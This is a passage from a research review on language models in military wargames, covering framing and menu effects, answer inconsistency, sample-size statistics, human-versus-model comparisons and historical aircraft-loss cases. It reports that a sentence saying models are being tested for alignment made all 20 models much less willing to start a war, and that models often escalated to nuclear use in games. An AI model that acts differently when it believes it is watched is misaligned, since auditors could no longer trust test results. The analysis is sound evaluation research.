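A change in wording can also make a model look much more peaceful. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. The prompt described five features of the war as either high or low: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each of the 32 combinations.

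The models then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Alignment means that a system acts in line with human goals. Across 12,800 answers, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model became less willing. The drop ranged from 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average fell almost to zero.

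The sentence also changed what the models responded to. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims on the other three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the probability of success and domestic support came to matter less. Across the models as a group, Chupilkin found no clear increase in the relative weight of civilian victims.

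The models were not necessarily faking. The sentence mentions human values, which might remind a model of civilian deaths even if it was not trying to impress an examiner. Chupilkin did not test the words "tested", "alignment" and "human values" separately. Still, the result makes it hard to compare studies that gave models different descriptions of the exercise. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions were real, while Touchent told them they were in an academic simulation.

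Jensen and colleagues also tried wording that should have the opposite effect, adding sentences that said the crisis endangered the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

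These effects are modest for sentences that practically invite a nuclear response, which suggests that alarming language alone did not make Payne's players so aggressive. But Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no territory to win or opponent to beat, so they did not test the kind of objective that seems to have mattered at Lawrence Livermore.

Other wording can reduce escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that references to law and self-determination strongly reduced it in a simulated dispute over Greenland. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising results from two simple changes that ordinary users could make, tested in a 14-day game with 27 possible actions like the one Rivera and colleagues used. That experiment used one small model without safety training, chosen because it was likely to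 escalate often. If users can reduce a model's escalation without retraining it, whoever writes the instructions has at least partial control over the tendency.

### Who is deciding, and what the war would cost

The facts of a scenario can matter more than its tone. An earlier experiment, *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, five scenarios resembling recent wars and crises, from a humanitarian intervention to an attack on a self-governing island. Chupilkin varied seven features of each scenario to make 640 versions in total, and ran every version 100 times. The model rated its willingness to order the operation on a scale from 0 to 100.

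| Feature changed | Effect on willingness |
|---|---|
| High domestic support | +25.6 points |
| High chance of victory | +22.9 |
| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 |
| High military deaths | −7.6 |
| Severe economic shock | −6.5 |
| High civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1.1 (not significant at the 5% level) |

The average score was 10 for the least favourable combination of features and 84 for the most favourable. The same model could therefore appear pacifist or hawkish depending on the facts it was given.

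The choice of model mattered too. Chupilkin gave one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, to four other models. On the same versions of it, GPT-4o's average score was 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39.1. Claude was also less willing to invade when victory was likely, while the other models were more willing. All of these models are now old, but the importance of winning seems to have lasted, since it also dominated the answers of most of the 20 newer models before the sentence about alignment was added.

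The country a model advises also affects its choices. When Jensen and colleagues put different states into the same scenario, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan.

This pattern may come from what the models have read about each country. Researchers examined a smaller set of answers by hand, and a quarter of those for China mentioned its no-first-use policy on nuclear weapons. If so, Panda and Reddie's point about public statements would apply in both directions, and a government's promises of restraint would make a model milder while its threats would make a model harsher.

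### Does the menu push models towards force?

A menu might distort a model's choice through the order of its options or by leaving out the action the model would otherwise have chosen. Jensen and colleagues checked for both. They shuffled the five escalation options on every run, so each position on the list should have received 20% of the answers if order didn't matter. The actual shares ranged from about 17% to 23%, too small a difference to explain much.

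The researchers also repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, and let models that chose it write their own recommendation. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 on other nuclear topics, such as arms control. Two of the researchers read all 40 recommendations without knowing which model had written them. In 28 cases, at least one of them judged the recommendation closest to the option the model usually chose. Of the other 12, eight were milder or more cooperative than the model's usual answer and four were more forceful.

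Many of the written recommendations combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. The menu therefore seems to have removed some nuance without pushing the models strongly towards force. This is limited evidence against blaming the menu for Payne's results. The models still saw the list before writing, and they made one decision rather than playing a long game in which an early choice from a menu affects everything that follows.

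### Asking the same question again

A different difficulty with free-form answers is that they vary a great deal. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise an American president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and used software to score how far each pair differed in meaning. A score of 0 means the texts are identical, and 1 usually means they are unrelated. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning produced 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning.

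Each of the five models gave answers that differed in meaning. Part of the variation came from the temperature, which sets how random a model's choice of words is. When the researchers lowered it from the usual 1 to 0.2, the answers still differed in more than wording and sentence order.

They then set the temperature to zero, so that the model always produced the most likely next word, and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, this caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2. An official who phrases a question slightly differently from a colleague may therefore get different advice, even from a model with no randomness.

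The score measures how much answers differ in any respect, not just in severity. In one pair of answers from GPT-4 that scored 0.73, both recommended going to the United Nations. One also proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer and holding back further troops, while the other proposed $200 million for automated ship defences and permission to use flares against Chinese vessels. The plans differ, but neither is close to war. Jensen and colleagues found that repeated answers often mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options, which is better evidence that the level of escalation varies.

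### Why more runs do not remove bias

Repeating a game deals with chance and nothing else. The rate of nuclear use that researchers observe can be thought of as a sum:

observed rate = rate without bias + effect of the model's bias + effect of the game's bias + chance.

Only the last part shrinks with more runs. Suppose a game's scoring raises a model's rate of nuclear use from 30% to 50%. With 20 runs, the margin of error around the 50% is about 22 percentage points either way. With 2,000 runs, it is about 2 points. The researchers would then have a precise estimate of 50%, but they could not tell from the data that the rate would have been 30% under different scoring. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher's scale that reads heavy. To detect the bias, the researchers would need to compare the results with those from another model, another set of rules or a group of people.

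In 20 of Payne's 21 games, at least one side reached the level he counts as tactical nuclear use. If the games are independent samples of how these models behave under these rules, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 76% to 99.9%. Even the bottom of that range is high, so chance is not a convincing explanation for the escalation.

But the interval applies only to more games between the same three models under the same rules. For language models in general, the sample size is three. All three reached tactical use in most of their games, which is statistically compatible with as few as 29% of all language models doing so. The true share could be even lower. The calculation assumes that Payne picked his models at random, but he chose leading products from three American companies. More games between these three would not narrow this second interval, and neither calculation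 measures how much of the escalation came from the scoring and the briefings.

### Four versions of one crisis

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would vary the two features they could not separate. The game would either give players a goal or let them choose their own, and players would either pick moves from a menu or write their own. Existing studies roughly cover three of these four combinations. The experiment would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, since a company might otherwise update the model halfway through.

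| | Menu of moves | Free-form moves |
|---|---|---|
| Game gives the goal | Payne's tournament | League and Dawson's third version |
| Players choose the goal | Not tried in either study | League and Dawson's first two versions |

If goals cause the escalation, nuclear use should be common in the top row and rare in the bottom one. If the menu causes it, nuclear use should be more common in the left-hand column than in the right. If the model escalates regardless of the game, all four rates should be high. The researchers would also need to record the goals that players choose for themselves. If a model adopts the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms when the game did not give it one, and then uses nuclear weapons to achieve it, that would be evidence of a disposition in the model.

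How many games this takes depends on how large a difference the researchers want to find. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the true rates of nuclear use in two versions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of games needed in each is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

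Telling 95% from 50% takes 7.85 × 0.2975 / 0.2025, or about 12 games per version. The approximation is rough for so few games, so it would be safer to play several more. Telling 95% from 85% takes 7.85 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 137 games per version and nearly 550 in total.

Researchers can run fewer games if goals matter about equally with and without a menu. They can then measure the effect of goals by comparing both versions in the top row with both in the bottom row. Detecting a 10-point difference this way would take about 69 games per version, or 276 altogether, which is in line with League and Dawson's estimate of a few hundred runs. Testing whether a menu matters more when the game also supplies the goal would take considerably more games.

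Free-form moves would need careful scoring. A nuclear strike is easy to recognise, but a scorer would have to judge whether an ambiguous troop movement is as severe as an item on the menu, and should not know which version the move came from. The prompts in both versions should also use the same wording about whether the game is real or a test, given how much one sentence changed Chupilkin's results.

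The evidence so far makes it unlikely that either the model or the game alone explains the escalation. GPT-5.2 hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios but nearly always did in Touchent's game, a difference that a fixed disposition can't explain. The rules of Touchent's game also can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 usually made opposite choices when they were winning it. The experiment could show how much the model and the game each contribute, for one model in one crisis. League and Dawson would then repeat it with other models to see whether the result generalizes.

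It would not separate the effects of human feedback from those of reading, because any finished model has been through both. To separate them, researchers could run the four versions on a model before and after its training on human ratings, which is possible with open-weight models whose developers release both stages. They could test Panda and Reddie's explanation by training one copy of a model further on writings about de-escalation and war termination and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then comparing how often each uses nuclear weapons.

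## What the studies can and cannot show about governments

Even if an experiment established why language models escalate in games, a government would still not know what to expect in a real crisis, because the result might not hold outside the study. Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that such results have this property, called external validity, and most of those reasons apply to games played by officers as well as games played by language models.

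### Playing without consequences

Ordering an airstrike in a wargame kills nobody and brings no real retaliation. Lin-Greenberg accepts that low stakes and a compressed timetable may lead players to take more risks than they would in a real operation. But imaginary deaths also arouse less anger than real ones, which should make players less aggressive. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so researchers cannot simply correct for them.

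The lack of real consequences matters less when a study compares two versions of a crisis. If it makes every team bolder by the same amount, the gap between the drone teams and the crewed teams stays the same. The gap changes only if consequences matter more in one version. Real deaths might enrage the officers who lost a crew and widen the gap. The prospect of a real war might instead restrain those officers and narrow it, because they were the ones planning to bomb a target.

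The timing is unrealistic too. Lin-Greenberg's teams had 30 minutes to write a plan, while the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. A government with days to decide can check who fired, consult its allies and send the other side a private message. But 30 minutes is far too long to represent an exchange of fire between autonomous weapons.

Games also give players what League and Dawson describe as a strong bias towards action that "runs contrary to reality". Players who have set aside an afternoon for a game probably don't want to spend it waiting, whereas real governments let many incidents pass. Restraint in a game is therefore stronger evidence of how governments would behave than escalation is. The drone teams held back despite this bias, while the players who sank a submarine in RAND's East Asia game may have acted because of it.

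Officers who play in wargames do not usually decide whether to bomb another country. Lin-Greenberg argues that their advice still shapes the options civilian leaders choose from, and that a planner who sends a drone instead of a crew may have changed a crisis before any politician hears about it. This is a good reason to study officers, but leaders don't always do what officers recommend.

Most of the players and respondents were also American or British. The CNAS survey included Indians, whose restraint over drones was much less clear. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people in China and Russia, but only about identifying aircraft. None of these experiments had Chinese or Russian officials playing their own governments.

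More games of the same kind would not solve this, because even a hundred more teams, though varied in temperament and experience, would still consist of American officers playing without consequences.

### The dispute over games without people

Panda and Reddie think a game between language models should not count as a wargame. They see a wargame as a way to observe human judgement under pressure. Players bring professional habits and beliefs they might never mention in an interview. How a team reaches its decision, such as which intelligence it ignored or whether it restrained its most aggressive member, can matter as much as the decision itself.

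Panda and Reddie argue that wargames between models produce data about models. They therefore call it a category error to treat a wargame as a search for the best move and conclude that software can play it faster and more cheaply. They would rather use AI to support human players by writing scenarios, helping a team think through the enemy's likely responses, and looking for patterns in hundreds of pages of notes.

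League and Dawson agree that games between models are better evidence about the models than about how people would fight. But they want to define wargaming as "a method for studying decision-maker cognition under strategic conditions", whoever or whatever the decision-maker is. They ask whether a wargame would stop being one if Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, played in it. They also argue on practical grounds that people and AI will increasingly make strategic decisions together, so a game without AI would leave out part of what it is supposed to study.

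This forecast is more plausible for advice and planning than for the order to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. The forecast also does little to justify a tournament like Payne's. If people and AI are going to decide together, a game with only AI or only people leaves out half of the team. League and Dawson want to study how far people adopt a model's answers, which requires putting people and a model in the same game.

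*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a recent game about an Arctic crisis in which players from NATO countries faced a Russia run by AI. The designers gave the AI a weighted model of Russia's priorities, institutions and limits on escalation, and it chose its own moves each turn. NSI found that the AI could sustain behaviour that shaped the crisis and put the human players under pressure. This addresses a weakness of Lin-Greenberg's games, in which nobody played the rival. But the AI was an enemy rather than an adviser, so the game did not test how people make decisions with AI's help. The AI's portrayal of Russia also could be only as realistic as the weights in the designers' model.

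Others accept that model games cannot predict a war and use them for other purposes. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes running a model hundreds of times through future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, to map the routes a crisis could take. In these runs, leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, rather than when their state was about to collapse. The strikes were usually limited, and decisive victories were rare.

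Keay reports reaching similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Keay had given the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and the model may have been repeating them.

Games played by AI models may not even be a good guide to how the same models behave in real use. Adding one sentence about a test made all 20 models Chupilkin studied less willing to start a war. Chupilkin warns against treating the models' low scores as a sign that they are safe for military use, and recommends that auditors compare settings where the test is obvious with settings where it is not.

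### 214 experts and a misfire

The most direct way to find out whether models play like people is to give both the same game. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, does this with 214 people from universities, the military, intelligence agencies and government, who played in 48 teams. (The version in the 2024 conference proceedings covers only the first 107 players, in 21 teams.)

The players advised the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Small Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and one had fired light weapons at a helicopter without hitting anyone. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. A new AI system could run the group's defences, either on its own or with a person approving each shot.

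Each team set the rules for opening fire. In the briefing, Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the AI's stated accuracy in assessing threats (70–85% or 95–99%) and its crew's stated level of training (basic or thorough).

In the second move, the president had switched on the system regardless of the team's advice. A destroyer had fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Some teams then learned that China was claiming control of the air and sea around Taiwan. Other teams learned that China had condemned the attack and announced exercises, but had pulled its boats back. Every team planned a response from a list that ranged from diplomacy to invasion but included no nuclear option.

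GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. In each game, a single model wrote the discussion for a team of six and then stated the team's choices. There were 80 games for each setting.

The human teams responded to China's behaviour after the misfire. Neither the AI's accuracy nor the crew's training had a significant effect on their choices. But with 24 teams reading each version, a comparison on any one option would reliably detect only differences of about 38 percentage points or more, such as 69% against 31%, so this result does not prove that people ignore such information. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern as the people, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training.

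In the table, a match means that a model chose an action about as often as people did, with no statistically significant difference. The last two columns show how often teams acted aggressively in the second move, grouped by what they did in the first.

| Players | Actions matching people, out of 21 | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|---|
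| Human teams | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The label "aggressive" is very broad, which makes the high percentages less alarming. In the second move, it covers gathering foreign intelligence and even preserving the status quo, while only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. The differences between players are more informative. An early choice to de-escalate lowered the chance of later aggression by 29 percentage points for people and 26 for GPT-4, but by only 13 or 14 for the other two models.

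The models did not always choose more force than people. In the first move, all three were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI pick targets, as long as a person decided when to shoot. After the misfire, all three were more likely than people to increase domestic weapons production.

Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 about 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. That priority ranked last, and the model may have given more weight to protecting American lives. The human participants always received the priorities, so the experiment cannot show whether the priorities affected them in the same way.

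The simulations least resembled human play in their discussions. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them that they had to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. In real teams, disagreement can change the outcome. On one of Lin-Greenberg's crewed teams, one officer wanted only to move forces into position and another wanted to hit a whole company of missile launchers. The team settled on striking a single site.

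Yet lengthening these discussions made all three models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. It also led the models to choose more actions in total, moving them further from the human average. Lamparth and colleagues settled on about 1,050 words per move after seeing these results, so some of the agreement between the models and people may come from that choice.

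Some results also changed as the study grew. In the proceedings version, the AI's accuracy affected the choices of both models tested, and the simulated teams seemed more willing than people to escalate in the first move. With all 214 players, the effect of accuracy disappeared and the first-move results looked more mixed. The number of matching actions rose from 13 to 16 for GPT-3.5 and from 8 to 10 for GPT-4.

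All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with current ones. The nearest substitute is *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, which compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with American MBA students. The scenarios covered Taiwan, the Middle East, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

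Each decision offered three to six options, so picking at random would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models did hardly better than that. The fall may be due as much to the students as to the models. The number of decisions implies that only one student team played each country or organisation, and a second team might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. Lamparth and colleagues' 48 teams are a better standard because they show how much people's choices vary.

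### Aircraft lost in real crises

Historical cases offer another check on the drone experiments because the leaders involved faced real consequences. The table lists nine well-known aircraft losses. A strike means an armed attack by the country that lost the aircraft.

| Year | Aircraft lost | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | American U-2 over the Soviet Union, pilot captured | No strike |
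| 1962 | American U-2 over Cuba, pilot killed | No strike |
| 1969 | American reconnaissance plane off North Korea, 31 killed | Mobilised forces, no strike |
| 2015 | Russian drone over Turkey | No visible response |
| 2015 | Russian jet near the Turkish–Syrian border, pilot killed | Strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys |
| 2017 | Iranian drone over Pakistan | No public comment |
| 2018 | Israeli F-16 during a raid on Syria, pilot survived | Strikes on Syrian air defences |
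| 2019 | American drone near Iran | Cyberattack |
| 2023 | American drone over the Black Sea, after a collision with a Russian aircraft | No strike |

None of the four drone losses led to a strike, compared with two of the five crewed losses. This fits Lin-Greenberg's theory but is weak support for it. If the type of aircraft made no difference, both strikes would still fall among the crewed cases 28% of the time (10 of 36 possible pairs). The cases are also not a random sample. Governments can keep quiet about a lost drone, so the record probably leaves out many drone losses that led to no retaliation.

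The historical record fits the other half of the wargame result less well. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams with crewed aircraft chose strikes after four deaths, but the United States did not strike North Korea after 31 deaths. In 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy did not retaliate, although he said that the United States should attack the missile sites if they fired on more planes. These cases suggest that presidents are more cautious than officers in a game, as the sceptics would expect.

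The cases differed in many other ways. In 1969 the United States was already fighting in Vietnam, and bombing North Korea could have started a second war in Asia. In 1962 a strike on Cuba risked nuclear war. Russia had a much easier target in 2015, because it was already bombing Syria and could punish Turkey's rebel allies there without attacking Turkey. It also had a grievance against the rebels, who had shot one of the jet's two airmen as he parachuted down.

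In the Israeli case, the pilot survived, but Alnajar reports that Israel still destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. This fits the survey finding that officers retaliate more for the loss of a crewed aircraft even when nobody dies. But Israel flew regularly over Syria, so it had a military reason to remove the defences whether or not it was angry.

The 2019 case comes closest to showing why a leader held back. Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, about 30 times the price of a Predator. Donald Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and added that a crew would have made a big difference. The price evidently mattered less than the absence of people, as Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts. But Trump also said that he had called off a planned strike shortly before it was due to happen, so restraint was by no means automatic. His public explanation may also leave out some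 of his reasons.

More recent incidents mostly concern the decision to shoot. ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that in September 2026 NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania and a Russian warship fired flares at a Danish helicopter. A year earlier, NATO had intercepted three Russian jets over Estonia without firing. Estonia then expelled a Russian diplomat, according to MIT News. The helicopter and the jets were treated more mildly than the drone, as crewed aircraft were in Lin-Greenberg's games.

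The drones posed a different problem from the jets, however. A pilot can turn back after a warning, but an armed drone may keep flying until it hits something. *NATO Fighter Jets Shoot Down Drone In Lithuanian Airspace* (Weeks, 2026) reports that officials said the drone over Lithuania carried explosives and had come from Belarus. The drones shot down over Estonia and Latvia were Ukrainian, according to the same article. Ukraine depends on NATO countries for support and had little reason to retaliate, so those cases provide almost no evidence of how a rival would react.

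Some drones also cross a border by accident. Turkey shot down another stray drone in December 2025 (Yaylali, 2025, *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*). *Drones Over Europe* (van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026) analyzes how international law should treat such unintended incidents, which lawyers are still debating. A government that believes an incursion was a mistake has less reason to escalate, whether or not the aircraft had a crew.

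The loss of a drone during a war is even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have shot down an American MQ-9 over the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*IRGC Claims Shot Down US MQ-9 Drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, so any American strike after the claim could have been part of that campaign. The case therefore can't show whether losing a drone makes a crisis escalate.

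Alnajar points out that the case studies in Lin-Greenberg's book stop in May 2022, before Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 and most of Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. Researchers need a fuller record, and listing every known incident, including those that led to nothing, would be more useful than adding a few famous cases.

### Which claims each method can support

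An experiment can be right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size. In Lin-Greenberg's survey, 21% of officers chose an airstrike after losing a drone and 57% after losing a pilot. If presidents ordered strikes a third as often as officers chose them, the figures would be 7% and 19%. Losing a pilot rather than a drone would still make a strike almost three times as likely, but the gap would shrink from 36 percentage points to 12.

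Estimating the chance of real escalation also requires knowing how often incidents happen. No experiment can measure this, because the researcher starts every game with an incident. The share of runs in which a model uses nuclear weapons is not the probability of a nuclear war, because it depends on the scenarios the researcher chose, which are usually far more dangerous than normal conditions.

A single game can show that a path to war is possible, but showing that a factor changes choices takes repeated games. League and Dawson complain that most wargames presented as experiments have lacked adequate statistics or enough baseline games for comparison.

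| Type of study | A path is possible | A factor changes choices | How large the effect is | How likely real escalation is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory wargame, played once | Yes, if the moves are realistic | No, because there is no second version | No | No |
| Comparative wargame | Yes | Yes, with enough games; seven give only a strong hint | Roughly, for similar players | No |
| Survey experiment | Weakly, because the researcher writes the scenario | Yes, for the people surveyed | Yes, for their answers, but not for a government's actions | No |
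| Game between language models | Yes for models; for people, it is only an idea to test | Yes, for the models and rules tested | Yes, for the same models and rules | No |
| Same game for people and models | Yes | Yes, and whether both respond alike | Roughly, for that game and those models | No |
| Real incidents | Yes, because it has happened | Rarely, because so much else differs | Rarely | Only with a full count that includes incidents that led to nothing |
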